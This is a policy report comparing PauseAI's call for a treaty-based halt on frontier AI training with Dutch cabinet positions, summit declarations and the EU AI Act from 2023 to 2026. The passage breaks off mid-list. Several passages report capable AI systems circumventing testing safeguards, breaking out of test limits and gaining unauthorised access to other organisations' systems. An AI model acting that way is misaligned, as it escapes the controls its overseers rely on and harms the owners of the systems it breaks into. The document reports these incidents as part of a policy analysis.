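# PauseAI's demands and the Dutch government's positions on frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

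## What PauseAI asks for, and what it has put to the Dutch government

PauseAI is a protest and lobbying movement that wants governments to agree, by treaty, to halt the training of the most powerful AI systems until developers can guarantee that those systems are safe. Joep Meindertsma, the former head of a Dutch IT company, founded it in Utrecht in May 2023. Its demands concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers produce these models in training runs, which often last months and use large numbers of specialised chips to adjust a model's parameters (the internal numbers that determine its output) to fit a huge body of text and other data. The size of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes, and frontier runs take more than 10²⁵.

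The Dutch cabinet, made up of the ministers and state secretaries, negotiates treaties and represents the country at international summits. Parliament is a separate body, and members of its lower chamber, the House of Representatives, question the cabinet and vote on motions. Motions express requests or opinions, and the cabinet has no legal duty to carry them out. A House majority for a pause would embarrass a cabinet that opposed one, but it would not make a pause Dutch policy.

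### A global organisation with a Dutch legal form

In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, an appeal for funds from mid-2026, da Rui and PauseAI's current chief executive, Maxime Fournes, write that Meindertsma built the movement from a server on the chat platform Discord and that only a handful of people came to its first protest. By mid-2026 the movement had groups in more than fifteen countries and had run for three years on less than $600,000 in total.

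According to its *Legal Information* page, PauseAI's legal entity is Stichting PauseAI, a Dutch foundation that dates from 13 February 2024, has held Dutch charity status since that day and has its address in Zeist, near Utrecht. Meindertsma chairs the board. Its secretary is Otto Barten, who also directs the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that informs the public about risks of human extinction. The foundation is the legal form of PauseAI Global, the international organisation, so its Dutch registration is not evidence of a strong Dutch campaign.

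Under its March 2026 charter, PauseAI is a federation of informal local groups and formally recognised chapters, which share a message but otherwise run their own work (PauseAI, 2026). PauseAI US is separate and has its own leadership. Da Rui and Fournes describe active chapters in Britain, France, Germany, Czechia and Australia, and a new one in Belgium, but none in the Netherlands. The sign-up page for a PauseAI protest in Amsterdam listed Benjamin Schmidt as host, and the co-lead of PauseAI Germany has the same name.

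### Why a pause, and why a treaty

PauseAI's reasoning starts from superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Da Rui and Fournes argue that companies are racing to build it before anyone knows how to control it, and that the companies either underestimate the difficulty or are reckless about it. The difficulty, known as the alignment problem, is getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. If a system more capable than its overseers pursues other goals, they may be unable to correct it or switch it off.

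In the Dutch weekly De Groene Amsterdammer, an activist argued by analogy that nobody can predict what a world with another intelligent species would look like, but that people's dealings with less intelligent species have not gone well for those species. The analogy explains why someone might worry, but it is little evidence of how likely that outcome is. In the same article, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio made a more guarded argument. He thought the systems of the time were far from an existential danger, but that the next one, two or five years were too uncertain to dismiss one. PauseAI's demand needs only Bengio's argument, because it puts the burden of proof on developers, who could not start a training run without guaranteeing safety. In an op-ed, Barten and Meindertsma also relied on authority, citing the hundreds of industry and science leaders who had ranked extinction from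 AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.

PauseAI has two reasons for demanding a halt instead of stricter rules for the models that companies sell. First, a finished model is tested after the training run, and if the danger lies in the existence of an uncontrollable system, a ban on selling it comes too late. PauseAI does want such tests, but warns against relying on them alone. Second, Da Rui and Fournes argue that a movement needs a single clear demand because it cannot rally people behind a carefully hedged set of policies. They call the pause an instrument that buys time, and say they would back a better one if it appeared. A government could therefore share PauseAI's aim, or even some of its measures, without accepting its demand for a pause.

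PauseAI asks for a treaty because, according to its *Theory of Change*, no company or country can be expected to pause alone. The first company to build a more powerful AI can earn a great deal of money, and the first country to do so can gain a great deal of power. *Theory of Change* offers two precedents, the treaties against blinding laser weapons and against CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer. Major powers had not staked their economic future on either technology. Da Rui and Fournes concede a similar point. They write that earlier moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, came about without a strong popular movement, but that the incentives to continue with AI are so strong that only organised public pressure could offset them.

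The movement has been less consistent about what one country should do alone. In its 2024 and 2025 proposals, PauseAI said that individual countries "can and should" pause at once, above all the United States, where virtually all the leading AI companies are based. Da Rui and Fournes write that the demand is a binding treaty and "never a unilateral pause", because a halt in the West alone invites the objection that China would win. The difference hardly matters in practice for the Netherlands, since a Dutch ban on frontier training would stop few training runs. The country can instead contribute its signature on a treaty, its diplomacy and its power over ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips.

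### What the treaty would contain

PauseAI's proposal, dated 9 October 2024, sets out the demand in full (PauseAI, 2024). World leaders would negotiate a treaty at a summit, and all UN member states would sign it. The treaty would create an international AI safety agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Developers would need the agency's approval before a training run above a certain size and again before deploying the resulting model. The second approval would depend on evaluations and on red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model do harm. The agency would also convene regular meetings on the progress of safety research.

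On top of this licensing system comes the pause proper. Nobody could train a general AI system more powerful than GPT-4, the model that OpenAI released in March 2023, without a guarantee that it would be safe. A model counts as more powerful if it meets any one of three tests:

- it has more than 10¹² parameters (a trillion);
- its training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP;
- its developers or regulators expect its capabilities to exceed those of GPT-4.

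The first two are simple to apply, because a developer has to choose the size of the model and the amount of data before starting. A standard estimate puts the FLOP in a training run at 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. The six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. Take a model with exactly 10¹² parameters and train it on 1.7 × 10¹² tokens:

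6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹² ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Such a model sits at the limit on both counts. A model a tenth of the size, with 10¹¹ parameters, passes the parameter test easily but reaches the same 10²⁵ FLOP if its developer trains it on ten times as much text, about 17 trillion tokens. The FLOP test is there for cases like this. (The EU AI Act uses the same figure, though to impose duties and not a ban.)

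Developers would need the agency's approval for much smaller models. PauseAI's example of a threshold is one billion parameters, a thousandth of the limit for the pause. By a common rule of thumb, a developer would train a model of that size on about 20 billion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, some 80,000 times less than 10²⁵. OpenAI's GPT-2 was already larger in 2019. PauseAI offers the number only as an illustration, but if negotiators adopted it, the agency would be licensing a large part of AI research, including work by university groups and small companies as well as frontier laboratories.

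The third test is the hardest to apply, because somebody has to predict what the model will be able to do before training starts. It also matters more each year, since better methods let developers reach a given level of ability with less computation. When PauseAI published the proposal, GPT-4 was still close to the frontier. By December 2026, frontier models are well past it, and so are many cheap ones. Taken literally, the rule would now stop nearly every new general-purpose model of commercial interest, including models weaker than those people already use every day. PauseAI lists no measure for destroying models that companies have already trained. The treaty would therefore freeze development at whatever level it had reached when the treaty took effect, and a developer who wanted to rebuild an ordinary model from scratch would need a safety guarantee for it.

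Narrow systems are exempt. PauseAI's example is image recognition that helps to diagnose cancer.

To detect secret training runs, PauseAI would have inspectors visit data centres, chip factories and AI developers. Authorities would also track specialised chips, monitor energy use, trace financial transactions and reward whistleblowers, and the chips could report their location or use. PauseAI considers this feasible because so few companies make up the supply chain for AI chips. Most of these methods detect large quantities of hardware and electricity, so they work well for the FLOP limit. They work badly for the capability test, because a small, efficient run that produces a model better than GPT-4 uses much less of both.

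PauseAI anticipates this problem. Training costs fall as hardware and algorithms improve, and PauseAI warns in its proposal that people may one day be able to train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on consumer hardware. Its long-term measures are therefore much more intrusive than the treaty. PauseAI says governments should consider limiting the publication of more efficient training algorithms, and cites the Transformer, the design behind virtually all recent progress, as an example of an advance that can arrive at any time. It says they should also consider limiting hardware progress by restricting lithography (the printing of circuits onto chips), chip design and new approaches such as quantum computing. Critics who fear that a pause would need ever wider controls can find support in these proposals.

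Two further measures would slow development without a treaty. One would ban training AI on copyrighted material, and the other would make a model's creators liable for crimes people commit with it.

### How the proposal has changed

In the version dated 4 February 2025, PauseAI (2025) replaced the comparison to GPT-4 with an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of academic and professional subjects. OpenAI had reported almost exactly that score for GPT-4, so the threshold stayed at the same level but became easier to measure. The limits on parameters and FLOP did not change.

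PauseAI changed its proposed route to a treaty. Three AI summits had by then produced nothing legally binding, and PauseAI concluded that ordinary treaty-making was too slow and too easy to block. It now wanted a new process that no single country could veto, with both the United States and China taking part and support from all countries. These demands conflict, because if American and Chinese participation is crucial, either country can veto the process in practice, whatever its rules.

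In an April 2026 version of its proposal, PauseAI (2026) named the agency the AI Safety Agency and added a power for the countries that sign. A sufficiently large coalition of them could veto the deployment of a superhuman AI system even if it was safe, so safety alone would no longer be enough to end the pause for that system. The coalition could also object to the instructions or values that the system's makers had given it. This builds on the proposal's earlier view that superintelligence is too powerful for any one company or country to control.

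The proposals of 2024 and 2025 would keep a pause in place until people know how to build the systems safely and keep them under democratic control. If the alignment problem turns out to be unsolvable, PauseAI says the ban should be permanent. The 2026 charter sets a weaker condition, binding international safety standards, which governments could meet long before anyone solved alignment. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, found it unclear more generally which conditions should decide when such limits are relaxed. Barten co-wrote *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review that cites PauseAI's plan alongside a proposed global cap on computing power and a scheme to certify countries' oversight of AI. The review recommends its own conditional treaty.

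### What has reached Dutch politicians

There is little published record of direct contact. In 2023, before the first Dutch protest, the Amsterdam debating centre Pakhuis de Zwijger billed Meindertsma and Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz, a member of the House for the liberal party D66, on the programme for *AI existential risk and what to do about it*. She had recently filed a motion for more scientific research into AI safety, which the House had adopted unanimously. Research is much easier to vote for than a halt, and nothing connects the motion to PauseAI.

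The first Dutch protest followed on 11 August 2023. Campaign for AI Safety, an allied group, announced it as a one-hour gathering at the Wijnhaven in The Hague. The group later reported that activists gave speeches, handed out flyers and called on their government to prioritize reducing the risks of AI. PauseAI (2023) also scheduled protests in seven places, including The Hague, for 21 October 2023, shortly before the first international AI safety summit.

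PauseAI's clearest demand to the Dutch state came at a gathering of about 25 people in Amsterdam on 13 December 2025. There, PauseAI (2025) called on the government and ASML to supply chip machines only to customers that commit to a moratorium on superintelligence. This demand is more specific than anything in the general proposal, and hardly any other country could meet it.

This record contains no PauseAI petition to the House, letter to a minister or formal meeting with members of parliament. By contrast, Da Rui and Fournes report that the German chapter briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, and that eight members of the European Parliament attended a PauseAI conference in Brussels in February 2026. They also argue that politicians who privately accept the case for a pause will not act on it until they see voters who care. If they are right, 25 people in Amsterdam put very little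 pressure on a cabinet. Any comparison with Dutch policy has to rest mainly on PauseAI's general proposal, along with its one specifically Dutch demand, which concerns ASML.

Others have since put similar demands to the same addressees. In August 2026 the campaign group WeMove Europe launched a Dutch-language petition to the EU institutions and the member states, *AI voor mensen, niet voor techmiljardairs!* (2026). It calls for an international supervisory body and a temporary pause on dangerous AI systems until their developers prove to independent inspectors that the systems are safe. In June 2026 the House's committee on public expenditure asked the cabinet what it would do if AI became smarter than people, and at what point "we" would stop its further development or regulate it more. Aerdts began the reply, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2026), by observing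 that AI is getting better step by step at more and more tasks.

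## What the Netherlands signed at the AI summits and after

Between November 2023 and November 2026 the Netherlands signed several international declarations on AI, none of which is a treaty. The Dutch constitution normally requires parliament to approve a treaty before it binds the country, but ministers can join a political declaration on their own authority, and a government that ignores one faces embarrassment at most. The declarations are still good evidence of which dangers the cabinet would acknowledge in public and which remedies it would support. PauseAI wants a halt to training, so the wording on training matters most when comparing its demands with the government's positions.

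### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The British government hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The Netherlands was one of 28 countries that, together with the EU, joined *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. The United States and China also joined. The document lists countries but not delegates.

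The countries wrote that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Deliberate harm comes from people who misuse a model. They linked unintentional harm to "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", the alignment problem on which PauseAI builds its case. They added that the risks are hard to predict because nobody fully understands what these models can do, and they worried most about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

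Half a year after PauseAI was founded, the Dutch government had accepted much of the movement's view of the risks. However, the declaration does not mention extinction or superintelligence, and it warns of what could happen but does not estimate how likely that is.

The remedies are much less substantial. The countries' agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop domestic policies that match those risks, which they expected to vary with national circumstances and law. They assigned developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, to be met through testing and other measures, and encouraged them to be open about their plans. They also agreed that governments should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. They affirmed that safety matters across the whole life of an AI system, which in principle includes its training,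 but no country committed to limit, license or even register training runs.

The Bletchley summit opened eleven days after PauseAI's October protests. PauseAI wanted leaders to negotiate a treaty at a summit of this kind. The leaders and ministers who attended agreed to meet again in 2024.

### Seoul, May 2024

The second summit produced three separate texts, and the Netherlands joined only one of them.

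On 21 May 2024 the leaders of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, the United States and the EU agreed to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024, republished by the Australian Government). The Netherlands took part only through its EU membership. The leaders promised closer cooperation. In the text published by the UK government, they also welcomed an annexed statement of intent on the science of AI safety.

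The Dutch commitment is in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU agreed to the following day. China, which had joined the Bletchley declaration, is not among the countries listed. As Computer Weekly reported in *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*, the ministers agreed to work out together at what point an AI model's risks would become unacceptable without safeguards. They also agreed to develop safety tests that different countries could use alongside one another.

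In May 2024 the ministers took a real step beyond Bletchley by agreeing to look for a shared threshold for unacceptable risk, though they had not yet set one. Such a threshold would only superficially resemble PauseAI's proposal. PauseAI's main limits are set in parameters and FLOP, so a regulator can apply them before a training run begins. The ministers' threshold would depend on the level of risk a model presents, which a regulator can mostly establish only by testing a model that already exists. A model beyond that threshold could still go ahead if its developer added adequate safeguards.

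The third text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, came from companies. According to CFG, a Brussels think tank, 16 organisations that develop advanced AI voluntarily agreed to it. Each was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, setting out how it would assess and handle severe risks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. This promise is the closest thing to a pause that was agreed in Seoul. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether it has crossed them, and no state, including the Netherlands, is a party to the commitments.

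The cabinet was less concerned about frontier AI than the wording of the Bletchley Declaration might suggest. A month after the Seoul summit, it answered written questions from the House (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg*, 2024). In a discussion of hallucination, the tendency of language models to present false statements as fact, the cabinet reported that it had argued at the OECD and the United Nations for safety rules for generative AI models. Members of the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA asked what the Netherlands was doing about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs at or above human level across a broad range of fields. The cabinet replied that scientists agreed nobody had yet achieved it, that it would follow developments closely, and that the EU AI Act would oblige developers to limit the risks if such models appeared. The members did not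 ask about a halt to AI development, and the cabinet did not raise the idea.

### Paris in 2025 and India in 2026

CFG wanted the third summit, held in Paris in February 2025, to turn the Seoul promises into action. It argued that other safety-critical industries already use international risk thresholds and that AI could do the same without harming innovation. The French envoy for AI, Anne Bouverot, had also said she wanted concrete actions rather than more voluntary commitments.

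The Netherlands and most other participants signed the Paris summit's final text, the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence. In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green count 57 signatory states and bodies, including the UN, the OECD and the European Commission. The three Oxford academics welcomed the move away from Bletchley's talk of existential threats. EPC, a Brussels think tank, criticised the same change in *The Paris Summit*. It found no substantial commitment to AI safety in the statement, even though the first full International AI Safety Report had just come out. It noted that much of the attention went to investment instead, including €109 billion in private money for AI infrastructure in France.

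As eTrade for all pointed out, the governments that signed in Paris only "noted" the commitments companies had made in Seoul nine months earlier. In diplomatic language, noting something is weaker than welcoming or endorsing it.

The United States and Britain refused to sign, for different reasons. The American vice-president, JD Vance, suggested in Paris that large AI companies may be protecting their own position when they ask for safety regulation. According to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published by the British security think tank RUSI, the British government complained that the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national safety concerns. RUSI took this as a possible sign that Britain was defending what the Bletchley summit had begun. Since a country could refuse to sign because it wanted either less or more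 on safety, the Dutch signature is poor evidence of the cabinet's position on frontier risk. It does show that the cabinet did not consider the missing safety commitments a reason to refuse.

PauseAI had lost patience with the series by then and no longer expected a treaty to come out of ordinary negotiations.

India hosted the next summit in February 2026 and organised its work under seven themes called chakras. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, argued in *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraint for AI") that voluntary principles end up abandoned, circumvented or ignored. Like PauseAI, it wanted an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and it thought that some of that agency's verification methods could carry over to data centres. The declaration of November 2026, which the Netherlands signed, lists the earlier efforts it builds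 on, including the companies' commitments from Seoul, but mentions neither the Indian summit nor the 2025 summit in Paris.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026

In July 2026 the cabinet sent parliament an international AI strategy, which it presented partly as its answer to a House motion from May 2024 (Dutch government, 2026). In September, outside the summit series, Norway and Finland launched a joint appeal on frontier risk to coincide with the UN General Assembly, and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, signed it.

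The Finnish presidency published the text on 21 September as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), with signatures from 20 countries and the European Commission. By the time the Dutch government published it a day later, 21 countries had signed, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The appeal remained open to further signatures. The first signatories included Germany, Canada, Spain, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but not the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India.

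The leaders opened with recent events. Capable AI systems, they wrote, had been "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". They also cited scientists and executives who warned that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. They then made three requests, each to a different group:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by experts who have enough access to judge the risks.
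- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to the necessary expertise.
- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore the creation of an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

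The third request is the closest that any text with a Dutch signature comes to PauseAI's treaty. PauseAI also wants an international agency, common standards, verification and a capability threshold, and in 2023 no government at Bletchley had proposed any such institution. But once the threshold is reached, PauseAI's plan stops training until somebody can guarantee safety, while the Call for Control only has states hold a meeting. States might agree at that meeting to stop training, but the leaders did not say so, and they asked the UN's members only to "explore" creating the institution.

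The request for mandatory testing is firmer, but the leaders addressed it to companies and did not say which authority would make the tests compulsory or what should happen if a model fails. PauseAI wants controls before both training and deployment. The Call for Control covers only the stage before deployment, and it asks for a test there instead of the permission PauseAI wants.

The leaders' own examples also fit poorly with their remedy of mandatory tests before release. A system that gets around a test's safeguards and breaks into real computers does its damage before release, while its developer is still examining it. Mandatory tests do little about that, which is why PauseAI wants to act before training. A government could answer that stricter containment during tests would solve the problem with far less disruption than a halt. The incidents by themselves do not settle which side is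 right, but they do weaken the assumption that the period before release is safe.

In France, Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* mentioned the country's absence in its headline. Stanciuc reported that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to broker his own global agreement during Britain's G20 presidency. In the Netherlands, The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) questioned whether global rules can work without the United States and China.

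### The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, November 2026

Seven weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron hosted France's own meeting at the Élysée Palace on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that around 50 people, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, joined the discussions by video. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also took part, but the United States did not sign the resulting Paris Call. China, Google and Meta did not sign it either.

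The Canadian and Dutch governments published different lists of signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on 10 November, lists nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It omits the Japanese firm Sakana AI, leaving nine companies, and all the civil society groups. Both lists group the countries under heads of state and government, so Jetten presumably signed for the Netherlands again.

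The Dutch and Canadian versions of the text also differ slightly. In the Dutch version, as in the host's own, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories call for immediate results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The Canadian version leaves out verification. This matters to anyone who hopes for a treaty, since countries will not give up an advantage unless they can check that others have done the same. But even the Dutch version mentions verification only in that list, and none of the detailed commitments that follow sets up a way to do it.

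Those commitments come under three headings. First, governments, researchers and developers will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It will focus on the misuse of models for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on models' growing autonomy, "including loss of control". The signatories will publish their evaluation results in a standard format, except for sensitive findings.

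Under the second heading, responsibility, developers promise to disclose what their models can do and what risks they know of. They also promise to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices and arrangements. A company that now gives outside evaluators little access could cite that last condition to justify continuing to do so. Governments recognise that the law must make clear who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. PauseAI's proposal on liability is harsher, since it extends to crimes by a model's users.

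The third heading covers warnings. Governments and companies will share information about serious incidents, including those in which people lose control of an AI system, and will develop rapid alerts. Governments will give whistleblowers a confidential way to report dangers without fear of reprisal. The signatories commit only to exploring whether a permanent mechanism for cooperation would help.

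Training comes up directly in one place. In the text that the Dutch government published, developers commit to mechanisms, such as restrictions, pauses and shutdowns, that can stop a model under their control, even while they are still training it or using it only in-house. No earlier text with a Dutch signature had connected a pause with training. But the clause has little in common with PauseAI's demand. It requires developers to be able to stop a training run, but it specifies no circumstance in which they must stop one and gives no outside authority the power to order it. PauseAI would not let a run above its limit start without a safety guarantee.

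The signatories of the Paris Call, companies included, also commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities establish or recognise, throughout a model's life. This may prove more useful to people who want limits. If an authority adopted a standard for training, or even a ceiling on it, the companies that signed would already have promised to comply. So far this is only a possibility, and the Paris Call neither requires any government to write such a standard nor sets a date for one.

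Stanciuc reported that CeSIA considers the Paris Call too weak. She also noted that the signatories had set no shared risk limits, although ministers had agreed in Seoul two and a half years earlier to look for them. The history of the summits supports CeSIA's criticism. The companies made voluntary promises in 2024, governments only noted them in 2025, and in 2026 the signatories again listed them as groundwork for further cooperation.

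Macron argued for the Paris Call on the grounds that AI is advancing fast, the risks to collective security are real, and everyone present had accepted commitments on evaluation, warnings and the responsibility of developers. The signatories added in the declaration that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. A voluntary declaration also has a practical advantage over a treaty between the countries that signed. Such a treaty would not bind the American government, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, American companies that Dutch or French law reaches only in part, have signed the declaration. Voluntary steps can also begin at once, and shared tests and incident reports would be useful to a future treaty body. But the companies can leave as easily as they joined, and Google and Meta never joined.

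PauseAI's French branch, Pause IA, was already preparing a march when the leaders met. *Une marche pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris* (Boero, 2026) announced it three days before the Paris Call, so it was not a response to the declaration. The plan was to walk from the American embassy to the Chinese one on 14 November and demand an international treaty to stop the race in AI. According to the organisers' notice in L'Agenda Militant Indépendant, *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l'IA*, they chose the date because Donald Trump was due in China on 18 November to meet Xi Jinping. The notice listed San Francisco, New York and Washington as the other cities with marches that day, but none in the Netherlands. The march was to finish at the Trocadéro, where the UN adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. The marchers addressed their demand to Trump and Xi,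 whose governments had signed neither of the autumn's two texts.

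## The Dutch position on the EU AI Act and in national policy

Unlike the declarations that Dutch ministers signed, the EU AI Act sets binding rules for frontier AI in the Netherlands. It entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The cabinet defends the Act as part of a wider policy aimed mostly at gaining more benefit from AI.

### The cabinet's case

In a December 2025 letter to the House, the Dutch government (2025) called AI both an opportunity and a responsibility. The ministers expected AI to add value in nearly every sector and raise productivity, for instance by helping to develop medicines and by cutting paperwork in healthcare so that staff have more time for a growing number of elderly patients. They also saw AI as a matter of security. They wrote that the United States and China were racing to be first to a breakthrough such as artificial general intelligence, and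 that Europe was behind. In their view, if Europe stayed behind, it would depend on foreign technology and have less say over the rules.

The cabinet wants to manage the risks with law, technical standards and European strength. *De Nederlandse Internationale AI-Strategie*, the Dutch government's international AI strategy of July 2026, argues that European rules carry more weight abroad when Europe enforces them well and can develop the technology itself. On this view, building AI in Europe is partly a way to make AI safer. PauseAI also starts from the race to develop AI, but concludes that everyone should stop.

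The Dutch intelligence and counterterrorism services concluded in December 2024 that AI would probably strengthen nearly all existing threats to the country. Nicolaï (2026), a senator for the Party for the Animals, quoted their analysis in questions to the cabinet. The services wrote that AI gaining control over people was "for now" no threat to national security, and they thought the chance of it becoming one very small. They expected most of the danger to come from people who deliberately misuse AI. If the services were right, better cyber defence and stronger European suppliers are sensible priorities, and a halt to training looks excessive.

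Nicolaï asked whether that assessment still held after OpenAI's models had broken out of their test limits in 2026 and compromised other organisations' systems. In the same week as Nicolaï's question, Prime Minister Jetten had signed the Call for Control, whose opening lines cite such incidents.

### What the AI Act requires of the largest models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which people can use for many different tasks. Every company that offers one in the EU must document the model's purpose, training methods and data, as Aerdts (2026), the state secretary for the digital economy, explained to the House in August 2026. Stricter rules apply to models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm in the EU that is specific to the most capable models. If training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that the model belongs to this class. Its developer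 must then also:

- evaluate the model, partly by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour;
- assess the systemic risks and reduce them;
- report serious incidents to the authorities;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the European Commission can place a smaller model in the class if it is just as capable. PauseAI's capability test has the same purpose but relies on predicting a model's capabilities, whereas the Commission can examine an existing model.

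PauseAI would prohibit developers from passing the same 10²⁵ FLOP threshold without a guarantee of safety. Under the AI Act, a developer does not need a permit to pass it, but must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will do so. The developer can continue training in the meantime.

The AI Office, which the Commission set up within its own organisation in February 2024, supervises frontier models, as the Dutch government informed the House at the time. Dutch regulators therefore have little authority over these models, and the cabinet exerts its influence through Brussels. Since August 2026 the Commission can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. It can also order them to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Such an order is the closest the Act comes to halting development, and it comes after the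 model has been trained. The Act's duties largely do not apply to a company that trains a model in the United States and keeps it for its own use, which is the situation PauseAI worries about.

The cabinet nevertheless sees the Act as evidence that Europe can set rules for American companies. In its December 2025 letter, it pointed to the code of practice for general-purpose models, published that July, which sets out how developers can meet their obligations. OpenAI, Google and Mistral had signed it. The cabinet called this a sign of the "Brussels effect", in which companies follow European rules elsewhere too because they do not want to lose the European market. Signing the code is voluntary, so the signatures alone are weak evidence. But Google signed the code and did not join the Paris Call, plausibly because the code helps companies comply with a law that carries fines.

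### Keeping the rules and simplifying them

General-purpose models were among the last points of dispute when the EU negotiated the Act in 2023. France, Germany and Italy wanted developers of these models to regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Three years later, the Dutch cabinet wrote in its international strategy that the Netherlands had pushed hard in the negotiations for a "robust" framework for responsible AI. Because this is the cabinet's own later account and concerns the Act in general, it is weak evidence that Dutch negotiators pushed for strict rules on the largest models in particular.

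In June 2025 the Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV, 2025), which advises the government and parliament on foreign policy, argued that regulation can encourage innovation, as it has with aircraft, cars and medicines. It advised the cabinet to keep the EU's existing digital laws and make sure they work, while supporting European industry.

The cabinet accepted this advice in December, but with a change of emphasis. It promised effective supervision of the AI Act and help for small companies that have to comply with it. It also argued for simpler European rules, as long as simplifying them did not undermine their aims. It wanted Europe to present itself to the world more as a place that invests in trustworthy AI than as one that restricts it. This position is compatible with defending the Act, but it also leaves room to weaken it, since people can disagree about whether a simpler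 rule still achieves its aim.

When the cabinet replied to the AIV, it was still assessing a package of simplifications that the European Commission had just proposed. The package included postponing the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that employers use to select job applicants. In 2026 the EU delayed these rules but not the duties for frontier models.

A proposal in the Dutch House would have gone further. On 2 September 2025 Valize (2025), a member for the far-right PVV, asked the cabinet to press in Brussels for a temporary pause in implementing the Act's obligations for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. He argued that unclear technical and legal requirements created financial and legal risks for small companies and developers, and cited dozens of European technology companies that had called for a two-year "stop the clock". He wanted the EU to clarify the requirements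 before enforcing them.

The House rejected the motion a week later. The VVD, BBB, JA21, FVD and PVV voted for it and all other parties voted against, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemming motie Formele Telecomraad d.d. 6 juni 2025* (2025). The five parties had won 72 of the 150 seats at the 2023 election, so the vote was fairly close. It also divided the three parties in the current coalition, which the Dutch government (2026) named in an April policy letter. The liberal-conservative VVD supported the motion, and D66 and the CDA opposed it.

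Valize's motion called for pausing the rules while companies went on developing AI, whereas PauseAI wanted to pause the development itself. If the EU had done what he asked, developers of the largest models would temporarily have had no European duty to evaluate them or report incidents.

### From a vision on generative AI to an international strategy

On 18 January 2024, less than three months after the Bletchley summit, *Kamerbrief bij overheidsbrede visie generatieve AI* (Van Huffelen, Adriaansens and Dijkgraaf, 2024) presented the House with a government-wide vision on generative AI. The government wrote that this technology, which produces text, images and computer code, must serve human well-being, prosperity, sustainability, justice and safety, and must always respect public values. In practice these are standards for how people use AI. In written questions published by the Tweede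 Kamer, members of the House complained that the vision was not very concrete about artificial general intelligence.

The AIV's advice of June 2025 widened the subject to foreign policy. The council mentioned in passing that some experts regard AI as an existential danger, but its own concern was that manipulation, surveillance and above all dependence on a handful of mostly American companies threatened democracy. It concluded that the Netherlands had more to gain from control over trustworthy and transparent AI than from joining a geopolitical race that serves those companies' private interests. PauseAI would agree about the race, but the AIV also wanted a group of European countries, with the Netherlands among the leaders, to build an alternative to American AI, which requires more European development.

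The AIV also reminded the cabinet of the motion by Six Dijkstra and others, which the House adopted in May 2024. According to the council's summary, the House wanted a strategy that used diplomacy to counter the development and use of disruptive autonomous systems worldwide. The motion came closer than anything else the House had adopted to a request to restrain development.

The strategy that followed in July 2026 is a good deal milder. Its three goals are:

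- to make Dutch and European AI more competitive;
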